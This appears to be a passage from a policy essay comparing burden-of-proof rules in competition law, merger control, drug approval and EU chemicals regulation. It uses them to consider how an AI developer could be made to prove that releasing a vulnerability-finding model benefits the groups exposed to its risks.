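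The Commission has sometimes gone further, holding that restrictions by object were "in principle" not eligible for exemption. Gerard (2012) cites several such cases in *Effects-based enforcement of Article 101 TFEU*. The European courts have historically kept exemption possible for these restrictions, but Gerard could recall no recent case in which they had overturned a finding that one didn't qualify.

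In 2009 the Court of Justice held that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had restricted competition by object when it charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines meant for export. But the Court also upheld a ruling that the Commission had not properly examined the company's claim for an exemption. In 2023, in a case about the proposed European Super League in soccer, the Court confirmed that even a restriction by object can qualify for an exemption if the firms prove all four conditions. Firms' right to seek an exemption for such restrictions is therefore largely settled, though it may be of little practical use to them.

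Which agreements are presumed harmful matters more. Gerard reviewed the Commission's decisions from 2000 through 2010, excluding those on hardcore cartels, and found that it had treated the agreement as a restriction by object in 17 of 18 infringement decisions. In some of these it assessed the effects anyway, occasionally in great detail. But the presumption saves the authority a lot of work, so the authority has a reason to stretch the category, and Gerard doubts that economists agree on a strong presumption of harm for much beyond industry-wide cartels.

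### The American and Australian tests

American courts shift the burden of proof between the parties. Under the "rule of reason", which covers most agreements, the challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant must then show the agreement's benefits. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

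The first step can be the hardest. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the government challenged American Express contracts that stopped shops from steering customers toward cheaper credit cards. It had shown that shops paid higher fees, but the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it also had to account for the effect on cardholders. The government lost at the first step, so the Court didn't have to decide whether the company's justification was good enough.

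*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) reached the third step. American colleges had agreed to limit what they gave their athletes, and defended the limits by arguing that fans value amateur sport. The trial judge found that the colleges could allow more generous education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, without driving fans away. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order against the limits on those benefits.

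Australia has a simpler test, and firms can seek approval before they act. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission may authorize an otherwise illegal agreement if it is satisfied that the likely public benefit outweighs the likely detriment. Benefits to people who never buy the product count, so the tire makers could include the benefit to pedestrians who avoid being hit by a car with a burst tire. In March 2020 the regulator used this power to let competing supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic, but did not allow them to agree on retail prices.

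| | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a challenge | After a challenge | Before the firms act |
| Harm to competition | The challenger proves it, or a rule presumes it | The challenger proves it, or a rule presumes it | The regulator weighs it in deciding the application |
| Benefits | The firms prove them | The defendant shows them | The applicants must satisfy the regulator |
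| Less restrictive route | The firms show that none would work as well | The challenger shows that one would | No separate condition, but the regulator can consider alternatives |
| Price fixing by rivals | Can qualify in theory, but very unlikely to | Normally illegal whatever its benefits | Can qualify if the public benefit is greater |

The choice between the two rules in the row on less restrictive routes matters for AI. If a developer wants to release a model that finds software flaws, the obvious alternative is to restrict it to vetted defenders. The European rule would require the developer to show that this restriction would lose much of the benefit. Under the American rule, an objector would have to show that it wouldn't. Most of the customer and usage data needed to show this belongs to the developer, so the European rule seems better suited to this case.

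### What would start the burden for an AI developer

Under a rule modeled on Article 101, an AI developer would have to prove benefits only after someone had proved a danger or the law had presumed one. Under the Australian test, firms apply for authorization before anyone has proved harm in their case, but they need it only for conduct that the law may already prohibit. Each system therefore needs a way to decide which conduct requires a justification.

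An AI regulator could make that decision case by case. If it adopted the European comparison with what would have happened otherwise, it would have to show that a model gives attackers significantly more help than the tools they already have. A developer might then not have to justify releasing a model that gives attackers no more help than a freely downloadable rival. The drawback is that the regulator would have to prove the danger, often with test results that only the developer has.

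The other option is to list certain capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, and presume that they are dangerous. The regulator would then have to prove only that the model has the capability. This is more practical, but the presumption would have less evidence behind it than the one against price fixing. Authorities have seen what many cartels did to prices, but they have seen far fewer releases of models with advanced attack capabilities. A list would therefore have to rely more on how bad the harm could be than on how often it has happened. Gerard's figures are also a reason to define the list narrowly, since a regulator that can presume harm may seldom try to prove it.

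European law also has a rule for agreements that nobody can reverse. The tire makers' separate projects may be impossible to revive once closed, so the Commission judges the closures on the facts at the time they happened. If enough rival projects existed then, the closures remain lawful even if all the rivals later fail. The Commission can still reconsider the joint sales, because the firms could stop them. Publishing a model for anyone to download is like closing the projects, since it can't be undone. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the regulator can still order it to withdraw access, which makes that kind of release more like the joint sales.

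## Showing that benefits reach the people who bear the risk

The second condition for an exemption is that consumers receive a fair share of the gain. A regulator could instead ask only whether the total gain exceeds the total harm. The same release can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Total welfare and fair shares

*Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (Williamson, 1968) makes the best-known case for judging a merger by its total gains and losses. It argues that the savings can easily outweigh the loss from higher prices, even if the merger creates a monopoly.

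Suppose two firms together sell 100 units at €10 each, the cost of making them. They merge, and the cost falls to €9 per unit. With less competition, the price rises to €11 and sales fall to 90. The merged firm saves €1 on each of the 90 units, or €90. People who would have bought the other ten units valued them at between €10 and €11 each, so they lose about €5 in all. The net gain is about €85.

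The remaining buyers also pay €90 more, but that money goes to the firm, so it doesn't change the total. Buyers as a group are €95 worse off, and the firm is €180 better off. The merger passes a total-welfare test even though its customers only lose. Williamson conceded that courts might reasonably ignore gains below a certain size, because claims of gains would be costly to examine.

A fair-share test requires the gain that reaches each affected group to be at least as large as that group's expected harm, whereas the total-welfare test requires only that the total gain across all groups exceed their total expected harm.

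Suppose an AI release brings benefits worth 100, of which 20 goes to outsiders and 80 to the developer and its customers. The release also exposes the outsiders to an expected harm of 30, such as a 10 percent chance of losing 300. It passes the total-welfare test because the total benefit of 100 exceeds the expected harm of 30, but it fails the fair-share test because the outsiders receive only 20. The developer and its customers could give the outsiders another 10 and still have 70 left. The fair-share test requires them to make this transfer, whereas the total-welfare test requires only that they be able to.

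Supporters of the total-welfare test can reply that governments can redistribute income through taxes and benefits, and that people who lose from one decision will gain from another. This argument is reasonable for a long series of unrelated mergers. It is less convincing if the same people bear the risk each time, or if money can't repair the harm.

European law applies a version of the fair-share test, but only to consumers in the affected market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors require the overall effect on these consumers to be at least neutral. They include businesses that buy the product as well as its final users. Some consumers may lose, as long as the group as a whole does not.

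### What determines pass-on

Pass-on, the part of a gain that reaches other people, depends heavily on competition. If many firms sell the same product and all of them save €1 a unit, each must cut its price by nearly €1 or lose customers. A monopolist with the same saving and a straight-line demand curve would cut its price by only 50 cents.

In a standard model with the same kind of demand curve, *n* identical firms each choose how much to produce. If they all make the same saving, the price falls by *n*/(*n* + 1) of it, which is two-thirds with two firms and 80 percent with four. If only one of the four makes the saving, the price falls by 20 percent of it. An agreement that weakens competition can therefore also reduce the share of its savings that reaches buyers.

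The Commission considers savings in marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more unit, more likely to bring prices down than savings in fixed costs. A firm deciding whether to sell one more unit compares the price with the marginal cost, and a cheaper head office doesn't affect that comparison. Lower fixed costs may eventually help customers, for example by letting a new firm enter the market, but this is slower and harder to prove. A cheaper training run lowers an AI developer's fixed costs, while making each answer cheaper to produce lowers its marginal cost.

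Delay also reduces the value of a gain. The Commission accepts late benefits, but they have to be larger, to make up for the earlier losses and because the Commission discounts future benefits. Suppose an agreement costs consumers €10 million a year for ten years, and its benefits run only from the fourth year to the tenth. At an illustrative discount rate of 5 percent, those benefits must be worth about €15.4 million a year for consumers to break even.

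### Cardholders and shops

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card, and the shop bears most of the cost. MasterCard set a default level for this fee. The Commission found that the fee restricted competition by limiting how far shops could bargain down their bank charges. The banks replied that the fee also paid for benefits to cardholders, which raised the question of whether one group's gains can excuse another group's costs.

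In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that cardholders' gains could count towards justifying MasterCard's fee, because shops and cardholders use the same payment system and each group affects the other. But those gains could not justify the fee by themselves when the harm fell on shops, the two groups weren't substantially the same people, and nobody had proved that shops gained anything appreciable. If shops had gained something, even too little to cover their costs, the Court would have allowed the gains of both groups to be added together, without requiring the groups to benefit equally.

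The European Commission summarized the ruling more bluntly, saying it confirmed that any advantages to cardholders could not compensate for the fee's disadvantages. That summary omits the possibility of adding the gains together, which could decide a closer case.

The table applies the three approaches to the earlier example, with a total gain of 100 and harm to outsiders of 30. It assumes the outsiders and the customers are connected the way shops and cardholders are.

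| Gain reaching outsiders | Outsiders' net position | Total-welfare test | MasterCard rule | Fair-share test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 20 | −10 | Passes | Can pass | Fails |
| 30 | 0 | Passes | Can pass | Passes |

The MasterCard rule therefore requires less than full compensation. However, the Court was applying the first condition, that there is a real gain, and didn't have to decide how much would count as a fair share for the shops.

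The Court also counted only the benefits of the fee itself, not those of the whole card system, because the system could work without the fee. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants to remove a model's cybersecurity blocks would have to show what removing them adds, and couldn't rely on everything the model does for its users.

### Washing machines and the environment

The Commission was once willing to count benefits to society as a whole. In the 1990s, members of CECED, an association of appliance makers, agreed to stop making and importing most washing machines in the four least efficient energy classes. Participants eventually accounted for about 95 percent of the European market. The agreement removed cheaper models from sale, and upgrading a machine raised its production cost by €6.30 to €60.

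The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) exempted the agreement. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they did laundry and what they paid for electricity. The average washing machine lasted 12 years, so most buyers would save much more than the extra cost.

The Commission then valued the reduction in pollution. CECED expected the agreement to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3.5 million tons by 2010. At the Commission's value of €41 to €61 a ton, that cut would be worth roughly €140 million to €210 million. After adding other pollutants, the Commission estimated that the benefit to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It considered this a fair share for users even if individual buyers gained nothing.

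That last statement is a strong claim, but the outcome didn't depend on it, because the electricity savings already compensated the buyers. The average also covered large differences between regions. The manufacturers estimated that a slightly stricter efficiency target would raise prices by 1 to 2 percent in northern Europe and by 8 to 14 percent in southern Europe and the United Kingdom.

The Treaty doesn't say whether "consumers" means only a product's buyers or also people in other markets, society at large or future generations. Brook (2019), in *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU*, shows that the Commission read the term broadly until 2004, when it began sharing its power to apply the exemption with national authorities. It worried that they would use the exemption to favor national interests, and its guidelines that year largely limited qualifying benefits to economic gains for consumers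 in the affected market.

National authorities didn't all follow. When British modeling agencies colluded on prices, the British authority refused to consider better working conditions for the models as a benefit, because models aren't the agencies' customers. The French authority, assessing a trade association's pricing method for orthopedic devices, counted savings to the national social security system as well as benefits to patients.

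### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace all regular supermarket chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square meter instead of 21, and the plan also included some environmental improvements. Supermarkets sold 95 percent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers who wanted the cheaper kind would have had almost nowhere else to buy it.

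The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) surveyed more than 1,600 consumers about what the changes were worth to them. *Valuing Sustainability* (van der Veer, 2015) explains the method, called conjoint analysis. Researchers ask people to choose between hypothetical products with different features and prices. Someone who picks the better-treated chicken at €10 a kilo over the regular one at €8 values the improvement at €2 a kilo or more. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate what consumers as a whole would pay for each feature.

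Consumers valued the whole package at 82 cents a kilo, mostly for the animals' welfare, but it would have added €1.46 a kilo to costs. If producers had passed on the full increase, consumers would have been 64 cents a kilo worse off. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* concluded that on balance they would not benefit.

The result depends on ACM's assumption about how much of the cost producers would have passed on. If they had passed on less than 56 percent, consumers would have gained overall. But the assumption was plausible, because the whole industry's marginal costs would have risen and supermarkets compete hard on the price of ordinary chicken. Competition leads firms to pass on shared cost increases in the same way as shared savings.

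The chickens would have received most of the benefit, but their welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. Dutch shoppers knew quite a lot about chicken farming, but Van der Veer worries that an authority that relies on willingness to pay may reject an equally worthwhile agreement because few people have heard of the problem.

ACM doubted that the agreement was necessary, which Van der Veer also disputed. ACM had noted that supermarkets already sold chicken from better-treated birds, but this was a niche product, and a supermarket that dropped its cheapest chicken while others kept theirs might have lost many customers. By 2020, however, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, virtually all supermarket chicken came from birds kept in better conditions than the abandoned plan would have required. This supports ACM's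 doubts, because it shows that the industry could reach the goal without the agreement, but it doesn't confirm the 82-cent estimate.

### Collective benefits

The Dutch economics ministry later drafted a rule that would count long-term benefits to society as a whole, but dropped it after the Commission objected that the exemption covers only direct benefits. In December 2016 ACM said that it would not act against sustainability agreements with broad social support if the government, citizens' representatives and businesses all favored them. Brook's *Priority-Setting as a Double-Edged Sword* finds that authorities in general seldom weigh such benefits openly and instead leave the agreements alone, so the companies get permission without having to prove that anyone benefits.

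The Commission's 2023 guidelines partly relaxed the earlier limits on which benefits count. They recognize three kinds of benefit to consumers. One comes from using the product, as when organic vegetables taste better. Another comes from caring about the product's effects on others, as when people pay more for a washing liquid because it pollutes less water. The third is a "collective benefit", such as cleaner air, which people receive whether or not they value the product.

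To rely on a collective benefit, firms must describe it clearly, show that it has occurred or is likely to, and identify who receives it. They must then prove that the product's consumers belong to this group or substantially overlap with it, and that the consumers' share of the benefit, plus any other gains they receive, outweighs the harm they suffer.

In the Commission's examples, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, but people who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertilizer. The benefit to those places therefore counts only if the buyers are willing to pay for it.

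Suppose cleaner fuel costs drivers an extra €100 million a year, and the cleaner air is worth €300 million a year, spread evenly over the population. If drivers are 40 percent of the population, they receive €120 million and the agreement can pass. If they are 25 percent, they receive €75 million and it fails, though society still gains €200 million. In the washing machine case, a social benefit seven times the added cost would be enough by itself only if the buyers who paid that cost received at least a seventh of the benefit.

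The Slaughter and May commentary *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* objects that this approach ignores wider groups, and contrasts it with the more ambitious British and Dutch policies. *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) points to a partial way around the problem. Agreements that help companies comply with international bans, such as those on child labor, may not count as restrictions, in which case nobody needs to prove that they benefit consumers.

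The critics are right that the rule can block agreements with very large benefits. But without it, companies could make their customers pay for a cause the companies had chosen and whose value they had estimated themselves. The Commission also admits it has little experience measuring collective benefits, so a looser rule would have relied heavily on the companies' own estimates.

### What an AI developer would have to show

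In these competition cases, customers bear the harm, and the dispute is about whether benefits to outsiders can make up for it. With a dangerous AI capability, customers often gain while outsiders bear much of the risk, so a rule that copied the word "consumers" from European law would protect the wrong group. The useful part is the principle that one group's gains don't excuse another group's losses unless the two groups are largely the same people.

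A developer that wanted to release a flaw-finding model without its blocks would first have to name the groups at risk, and how it divides them could decide the case. Suppose outsiders gain 35 and lose 30, so the release passes when they are counted as one group. Within those totals, patients of large hospitals might gain 32 and lose 10, while patients of small clinics gain 3 and lose 20. The regulator would notice the clinic patients' net loss only if it assessed the two groups separately. It can't keep dividing groups indefinitely, since almost any release will harm some individual, but it could separate groups that predictably differ in their exposure to attacks or their ability to use the defenses.

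The developer would then have to show how the gain reaches each group. A small clinic with no security staff will probably never use the model itself. It benefits if the company that makes its records software uses the model to find a flaw and releases a repair, and the clinic installs that repair before an attacker exploits the flaw. If these three steps have chances of 80, 75 and 50 percent, each assuming the previous steps succeeded, the clinic is protected 30 percent of the time. A developer that counted every flaw the model could find would overstate the clinic's benefit more than threefold.

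Finally, the developer would have to measure the gain. Customers' gains are relatively easy to measure, because customers choose whether to buy, and competition between developers can pass savings on to them through lower prices. A clinic's patients buy nothing from the developer, so a price cut doesn't help them unless the clinic or its suppliers use the savings to benefit them. They also can't avoid the risk by buying from someone else.

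A survey like the Dutch one would be a poor substitute. Few patients know what software their clinic runs or how likely it is to be hacked, and people with little money can't offer much for protection, however badly a leaked medical record would hurt them. The result would also depend on whether researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid the risk or what they would demand to accept it. The second amount is often much higher, and it seems fairer for people who never agreed to the risk.

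Clinics, their suppliers and their insurers hold most of the records of what happened to patients, so the developer might have to pay for a study or require customers to report their results as a condition of access.

When no figures are available, the Commission accepts other evidence of a collective benefit if it shows a clear and more than marginal positive effect on consumers. A developer might meet a similar standard for small clinics by producing records showing that most of them had installed a particular repair before attackers began using the flaw it fixed.

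## How much evidence is enough

A regulator could learn something about small clinics from records of installed repairs. It would still have to decide how many clinics the developer must cover, who collects the records, and what to conclude if the records are ambiguous. Competition law leaves most of this to the judgment of officials and courts, while American drug law prescribes a type of experiment. European chemicals law accepts many kinds of evidence, but an applicant that leaves significant doubt is supposed to lose.

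### Forecasts about agreements

The European Commission's 2004 guidelines require firms to document each gain's nature, likelihood, size, timing and link to the agreement, but don't specify how likely the gain has to be. The European Court of Justice addressed that question in *GlaxoSmithKline Services v Commission* (2009), a case about the higher prices the drug company charged Spanish wholesalers for medicines meant for export.

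Spain kept medicine prices low, so wholesalers could buy there and resell at a profit in countries such as the United Kingdom. GlaxoSmithKline argued that this trade cost it money it would otherwise have spent on research, so charging more for exports would lead to better medicines. The Commission, usually skeptical of such arguments, rejected this one, but a lower court found that the Commission had not properly answered the company's economic studies.

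The Court of Justice agreed. A firm has to support its claim with convincing arguments and evidence, but if these call for an answer and the authority gives none, the authority may lose on that point. The Court considered it enough for a forecast gain to be "sufficiently likely". It accepted that the Commission could decide this by asking whether the agreement would more likely than not bring an appreciable gain.

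That is roughly the ordinary civil standard, applied to the future. GlaxoSmithKline didn't have to name the medicines it would discover. But a likely gain can still be too small. Suppose an agreement has a 60 percent chance of bringing consumers €10 million and is certain to cost them €8 million. The gain is more likely than not, but its expected value is €6 million, so consumers lose €2 million on average.

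The judgment required the Commission to re-examine the claim but did not grant the exemption. Firms had few other decisions to learn from. Petit (2009) pointed out in *A Critical Review of the Guidelines on the Application of Article 81(3)* that the Commission had not yet taken any exemption decisions or issued any guidance letters under the self-assessment system that began in 2004. Firms knew which headings their evidence had to cover, but had no recent example of sufficient evidence.

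When the Commission writes a block exemption, it must decide for itself how much evidence is enough. In *Evidence-Based Legislation in EU Competition Law*, Sluijs (2022) studied how the Commission revised the block exemption for agreements between suppliers and distributors. The Commission used economic research as only one of many sources and paid particular attention to what interested parties said in consultations. Sluijs finds this striking in a field that relies heavily on economic evidence, and suspects that the Commission interpreted some of the research to suit policies it already preferred.

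### Mergers

Large mergers in Europe need the European Commission's advance approval, so the firms have to forecast their gains without any experience of the merged business. An AI developer would be in much the same position before a release. Most merging firms never have to prove a benefit, because the Commission must first find a problem. *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and cleared 95 percent without conditions.

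If the European Commission expects harm, the firms can claim savings or improvements. These gains count only if they are verifiable, specific to the merger, and beneficial to consumers in the markets where the harm would occur. A gain is verifiable if the Commission can be reasonably certain that it is likely to occur. It is specific to the merger if no realistic and less harmful alternative, such as a license or a joint venture, would achieve something similar. The Commission expects the firms to supply the evidence on alternatives too.

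The Commission chose this test itself. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, objects that the test doesn't appear in the Merger Regulation, the law the guidelines interpret. It argues that legislators wanted to invite claims of benefits without demanding excessive evidence.

Two attempts to buy the Dutch delivery company TNT Express show how the test works. UPS tried first, when only four companies, including UPS and TNT, ran integrated air and ground networks for express parcels across Europe. The two firms' own analysis pointed to higher prices in most countries if they merged. They argued that the merger would save about €500 million a year in management, administration, trucking and air transport.

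*The Role of the Efficiency Defence in EU Merger Control Proceedings* (Cardwell, 2017) explains why the firms' claimed savings did not save the merger. The Commission agreed that the firms had no realistic way to achieve the savings without merging. But it could not verify many of the savings on trucking and administration, and it doubted that a cheaper head office would lower the price of any particular delivery. It accepted a few of the claimed gains, decided they would not outweigh the price increases, and blocked the merger in 2013.

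FedEx then bid for TNT, and in January 2016 the Commission approved the purchase without conditions. This time it accepted the claimed efficiencies as valid and large enough to offset the possible harm. However, FedEx had been the weakest of the four networks in Europe, and the Commission ultimately called the harm hypothetical, so the benefits had much less to outweigh. Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* notes that, formally, the Commission has never approved a merger on the grounds that its benefits outweighed a significant harm it had identified.

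UPS won in court in 2017 because the Commission had relied on a final version of its economic model that the firms had not been able to examine. By then, FedEx owned TNT. A regulator that answers a developer's evidence with its own calculations would likewise have to disclose them in time for the developer to respond.

Firms are partly responsible for the poor record of such claims. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, observes that firms often mention benefits when they notify a merger but seldom present significant evidence. Cardwell explains that they may also fear a detailed defense of the benefits will sound like an admission that the merger is harmful. Even a large estimate of savings is weak evidence if firms can't connect the savings to the merger. Schild's editorial in *Competition Law & Policy Debate* (2016) gives the example of the American food distributor Sysco, which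 claimed $1 billion in savings from buying a rival but could not convince a judge that it needed the purchase to achieve them.

### The new European merger guidelines

The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on December 7, 2026. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they will apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027, and give detailed guidance on benefits, including innovation and investment that take longer to produce results. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). In an April interview, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, had warned that the Commission would not approve deals based on companies' "wishful thinking" (The Capitol Forum, *Ribera*, 2026).

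Under the draft that the Commission published that month, firms would present a "theory of benefit" early on, explaining how the merger would help consumers, and the Commission would examine it together with its own theory of harm. The firms would still have to prove the benefits, because they usually hold the relevant facts. They would have to quantify them where reasonably possible, and otherwise show their rough size. The most persuasive documents would be those that the firms had produced in the ordinary course of business, or that independent experts had written before the merger talks began.

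In its draft merger guidelines, the European Commission promised to apply the same standard of evidence to benefits as to harms. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* argues that the draft doesn't do this. For example, the Commission would not have to quantify the harm in every case, and could object to the loss of rivalry between two research programs without predicting what either would have invented. Firms that claimed a merger would increase innovation would have to show that the innovation was likely to succeed and to benefit consumers.

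Some of this difference is reasonable, since a firm can estimate its own savings more easily than an outsider can estimate a future price increase. The difference is harder to defend for innovation, where neither side knows what the laboratories will find. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by accepting a general fear of misuse while demanding a precise count of the attacks defenders will prevent.

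The draft was also strict about who must benefit. It would count gains outside the affected market only if those gains, alone or together with gains inside it, fully compensated substantially all the harmed consumers. This is closer to the fair-share test than to the MasterCard ruling, which left room for partial compensation. Wolters Kluwer prefers proposed British guidance, which would let the authority count benefits in any market in the United Kingdom. The British approach is simpler, but it would let a regulator excuse harm to one group because a different group gains.

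### Medicines

In 1962, the U.S. Congress began requiring companies to prove with "substantial evidence" that their drugs work. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from these investigations that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

Congress wanted drug companies to run demanding experiments, but it did not require them to persuade most of the medical profession. A Senate committee report explained that a company should be able to make a claim backed by adequate studies even if equally reliable studies pointed the other way. The drafters wanted to keep worthless drugs off the market without letting majority opinion exclude a new treatment.

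Controls are necessary because patients often recover without treatment. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with back pain would get better within a month on their own. A doctor who gives all 100 a worthless pill will see 60 recoveries, and can honestly testify that most patients improved after taking it. A trial that randomly gives 50 people the pill and 50 a dummy would find about 30 recoveries in each group. Testimony from more doctors doesn't help, because they all lack this comparison.

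Drug companies resisted this rule. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), a company defended a drug for premature labor with references to published work, an unpublished study and a sample of testimonial letters. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's regulations, which exclude isolated case reports and random experience, and warned that doctors' impressions are "treacherous" however strongly held. It also held that the company had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. The company had met a burden of production but still had to prove that the drug worked.

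The FDA's rules allow trials to compare a drug with a placebo, another dose, an existing treatment, no treatment, or past patients. Comparisons with past patients are most convincing when the disease has a predictable course, such as a cancer that almost always kills within months.

The law uses the plural "investigations," which the FDA long took to mean at least two. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might come from related uses of the drug or from research on how it works. Among drugs approved from 2005 to 2012, Downing and colleagues found that the FDA relied on a single main trial for 37 percent of approved uses. In early 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default.

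The change matters because a second trial helps screen out drugs that passed the first by luck. A worthless drug would pass a single trial about once in 40 attempts, but would pass two trials only about once in 1,600. If each trial costs $25 million, submitting a worthless drug is profitable on average once approval is worth more than $1 billion under a one-trial rule, compared with $80 billion under a two-trial rule. Confirmatory evidence narrows this gap, but less so if a worthless drug could also produce that evidence. The FDA's accelerated approval program relaxes a different part of the standard by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor.

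An AI developer could test a model's benefits with a randomized experiment. If 400 hospitals applied for a flaw-finding model, the developer could give it to a random 200 at once and to the others six months later, then compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired. This would be much better evidence than testimonials from the first 200. But the trial would understate the gain if a supplier repaired a flaw for all its customers, because the hospitals still waiting would benefit too. It would also provide little information about attacks on people outside both groups.

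### Chemicals

Under the European Union's chemicals regulation, known as REACH, companies may not use certain highly hazardous substances without authorization. A company can get authorization by showing that it adequately controls the risk, without proving any benefit. For substances with no known safe level of exposure, including many that cause cancer, the company must instead show that the socio-economic benefits of using the substance outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

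REACH therefore requires applicants to prove benefit when they cannot prove safety. Developers of powerful AI models with imperfect safeguards cannot prove safety either. The applicant submits a study of the risks, an analysis of alternatives, and usually an economic analysis of what would happen if it had to stop using the substance. Others can submit information about alternatives. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency review the file, and the Commission decides with representatives of the member states.

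Suppose a factory's use of a substance is expected to cause 0.2 cancers a year, and the applicant values each cancer at €5 million. The expected harm is then €1 million a year. If closing the line would cost society €8 million a year, the benefits of continued use exceed the harm. But if workers' true exposure is ten times the estimate, the harm is €10 million a year and exceeds the benefits. A precise estimate of profits therefore can't make up for poor measurements of exposure.

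In practice, the Commission has granted the great majority of the applications it has decided. The European courts have twice overturned authorizations because the Commission had been too willing to overlook doubts.

The first case was about lead chromates, yellow and red pigments that manufacturers use in paints and plastics. In 2016 the Commission authorized a Canadian company's European business to keep selling them for several uses. Sweden objected that safer pigments were available. The Commission had limited the authorization to uses where alternatives could not match the pigments' performance, and had asked for more information about those alternatives.

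In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's authorization of the pigments. The applicant must prove that no suitable alternative exists, so it loses if more than negligible uncertainty remains after everyone has submitted evidence. The Commission could not leave customers to work out later whether they needed the pigments. The Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

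The second case, *Parliament v Commission* (2023), concerned chromium trioxide, which companies use to plate metal parts and which causes lung cancer. Suppliers had applied for permission on behalf of many workplaces. The agency's experts warned that the exposure measurements might not represent all of them, but the Commission still granted most of the application and told the companies to collect better data. The Court of Justice annulled much of the decision. It held that conditions can reduce a risk the Commission has properly assessed, but can't replace evidence that should have been in the application.

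These rulings set a stricter standard than *GlaxoSmithKline*. A firm defending an agreement can succeed with a forecast that is probably right, even if real doubt remains, while an applicant under REACH has to remove nearly all the doubt about alternatives. If there is a 30 percent chance that a suitable substitute exists, the applicant would succeed under an ordinary civil standard but not under the rule in *Sweden v Commission*.

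The stricter standard makes sense for a carcinogen, but applying it to forecasts of how people will use an AI model would ban most releases. A regulator could apply the stricter standard only to facts the developer can check before release, such as whether a restricted version finds nearly as many flaws. The regulator could then accept a probable forecast of what defenders will do with the results.

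A REACH rule also weakens the burden of proof. Companies that applied on time may generally keep using a substance until the Commission decides, even after the ban would otherwise start, so an applicant with weak evidence can benefit from a slow procedure. The Court of Justice kept the chromium trioxide authorization in force for up to a year after its judgment because ending it at once would have removed the safety conditions without necessarily stopping the use.

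### When applicants produce the evidence

In all these fields, the side that wants permission produces most of the data, and it has a reason to design studies that will succeed. A drug company can compare its product with a weak dose of a rival drug, measure many outcomes, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Cardwell reports a similar worry that merging firms will submit only their most optimistic economic models, but thinks close scrutiny by the authorities limits the damage.

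Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed research comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies, and found that the industry-funded ones were about 27 percent more likely to report favorable results. The usual checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, so a reviewer who looks only for obvious mistakes may miss it. Part of the difference could have a cause other than bias, because companies may choose to test products that are more likely to work.

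Selective publication is easier to document. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials of antidepressants in FDA files with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the other 36, journals left out 22 and presented 11 as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA had judged 51 percent positive.

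The FDA had the correct figure because companies had to tell it about their trials before starting them. Preregistration makes this protection public. Researchers record the main outcome and planned analysis in advance, so others can notice a missing trial or a changed outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease and found that 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 after registration became standard. Other things also changed over the same period, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

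The Commission's preference for documents that predate merger talks is a similar but weaker safeguard. People writing before the talks had less reason to exaggerate, but managers who expect a merger can start writing optimistic memos early.

The regulator would also need to approve the outcome measure, because preregistration can't correct a badly chosen one, such as counting the flaws a model finds instead of the flaws defenders repair. Independent replication is a further check, particularly if the regulator chooses the team and the developer pays into a common fund instead of hiring the team directly. Replicating a laboratory test of a model is fairly cheap, but repeating a six-month hospital study is expensive, so for studies like that the regulator might settle for having outsiders collect the data or reanalyze the original records.

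| | Agreements | Mergers | Medicines | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Firms defending a restriction | Merging firms that claim benefits | Drug company | Company seeking authorization |
| Must prove | The four conditions for exemption | Gains that are verifiable, specific to the merger and good for the harmed consumers | The drug has its claimed effect, and is safe enough for its use | Benefits outweigh risks, and no suitable alternative exists |
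| Accepted evidence | Any convincing evidence, including forecasts | Business records, cost data and economic studies | Adequate and well-controlled trials | Exposure data, economic analysis and a study of alternatives |
| Who produces the data | Mostly the firms | Mostly the firms, with checks by the Commission | The company, with FDA review of the data | The applicant, with outside comments on alternatives |
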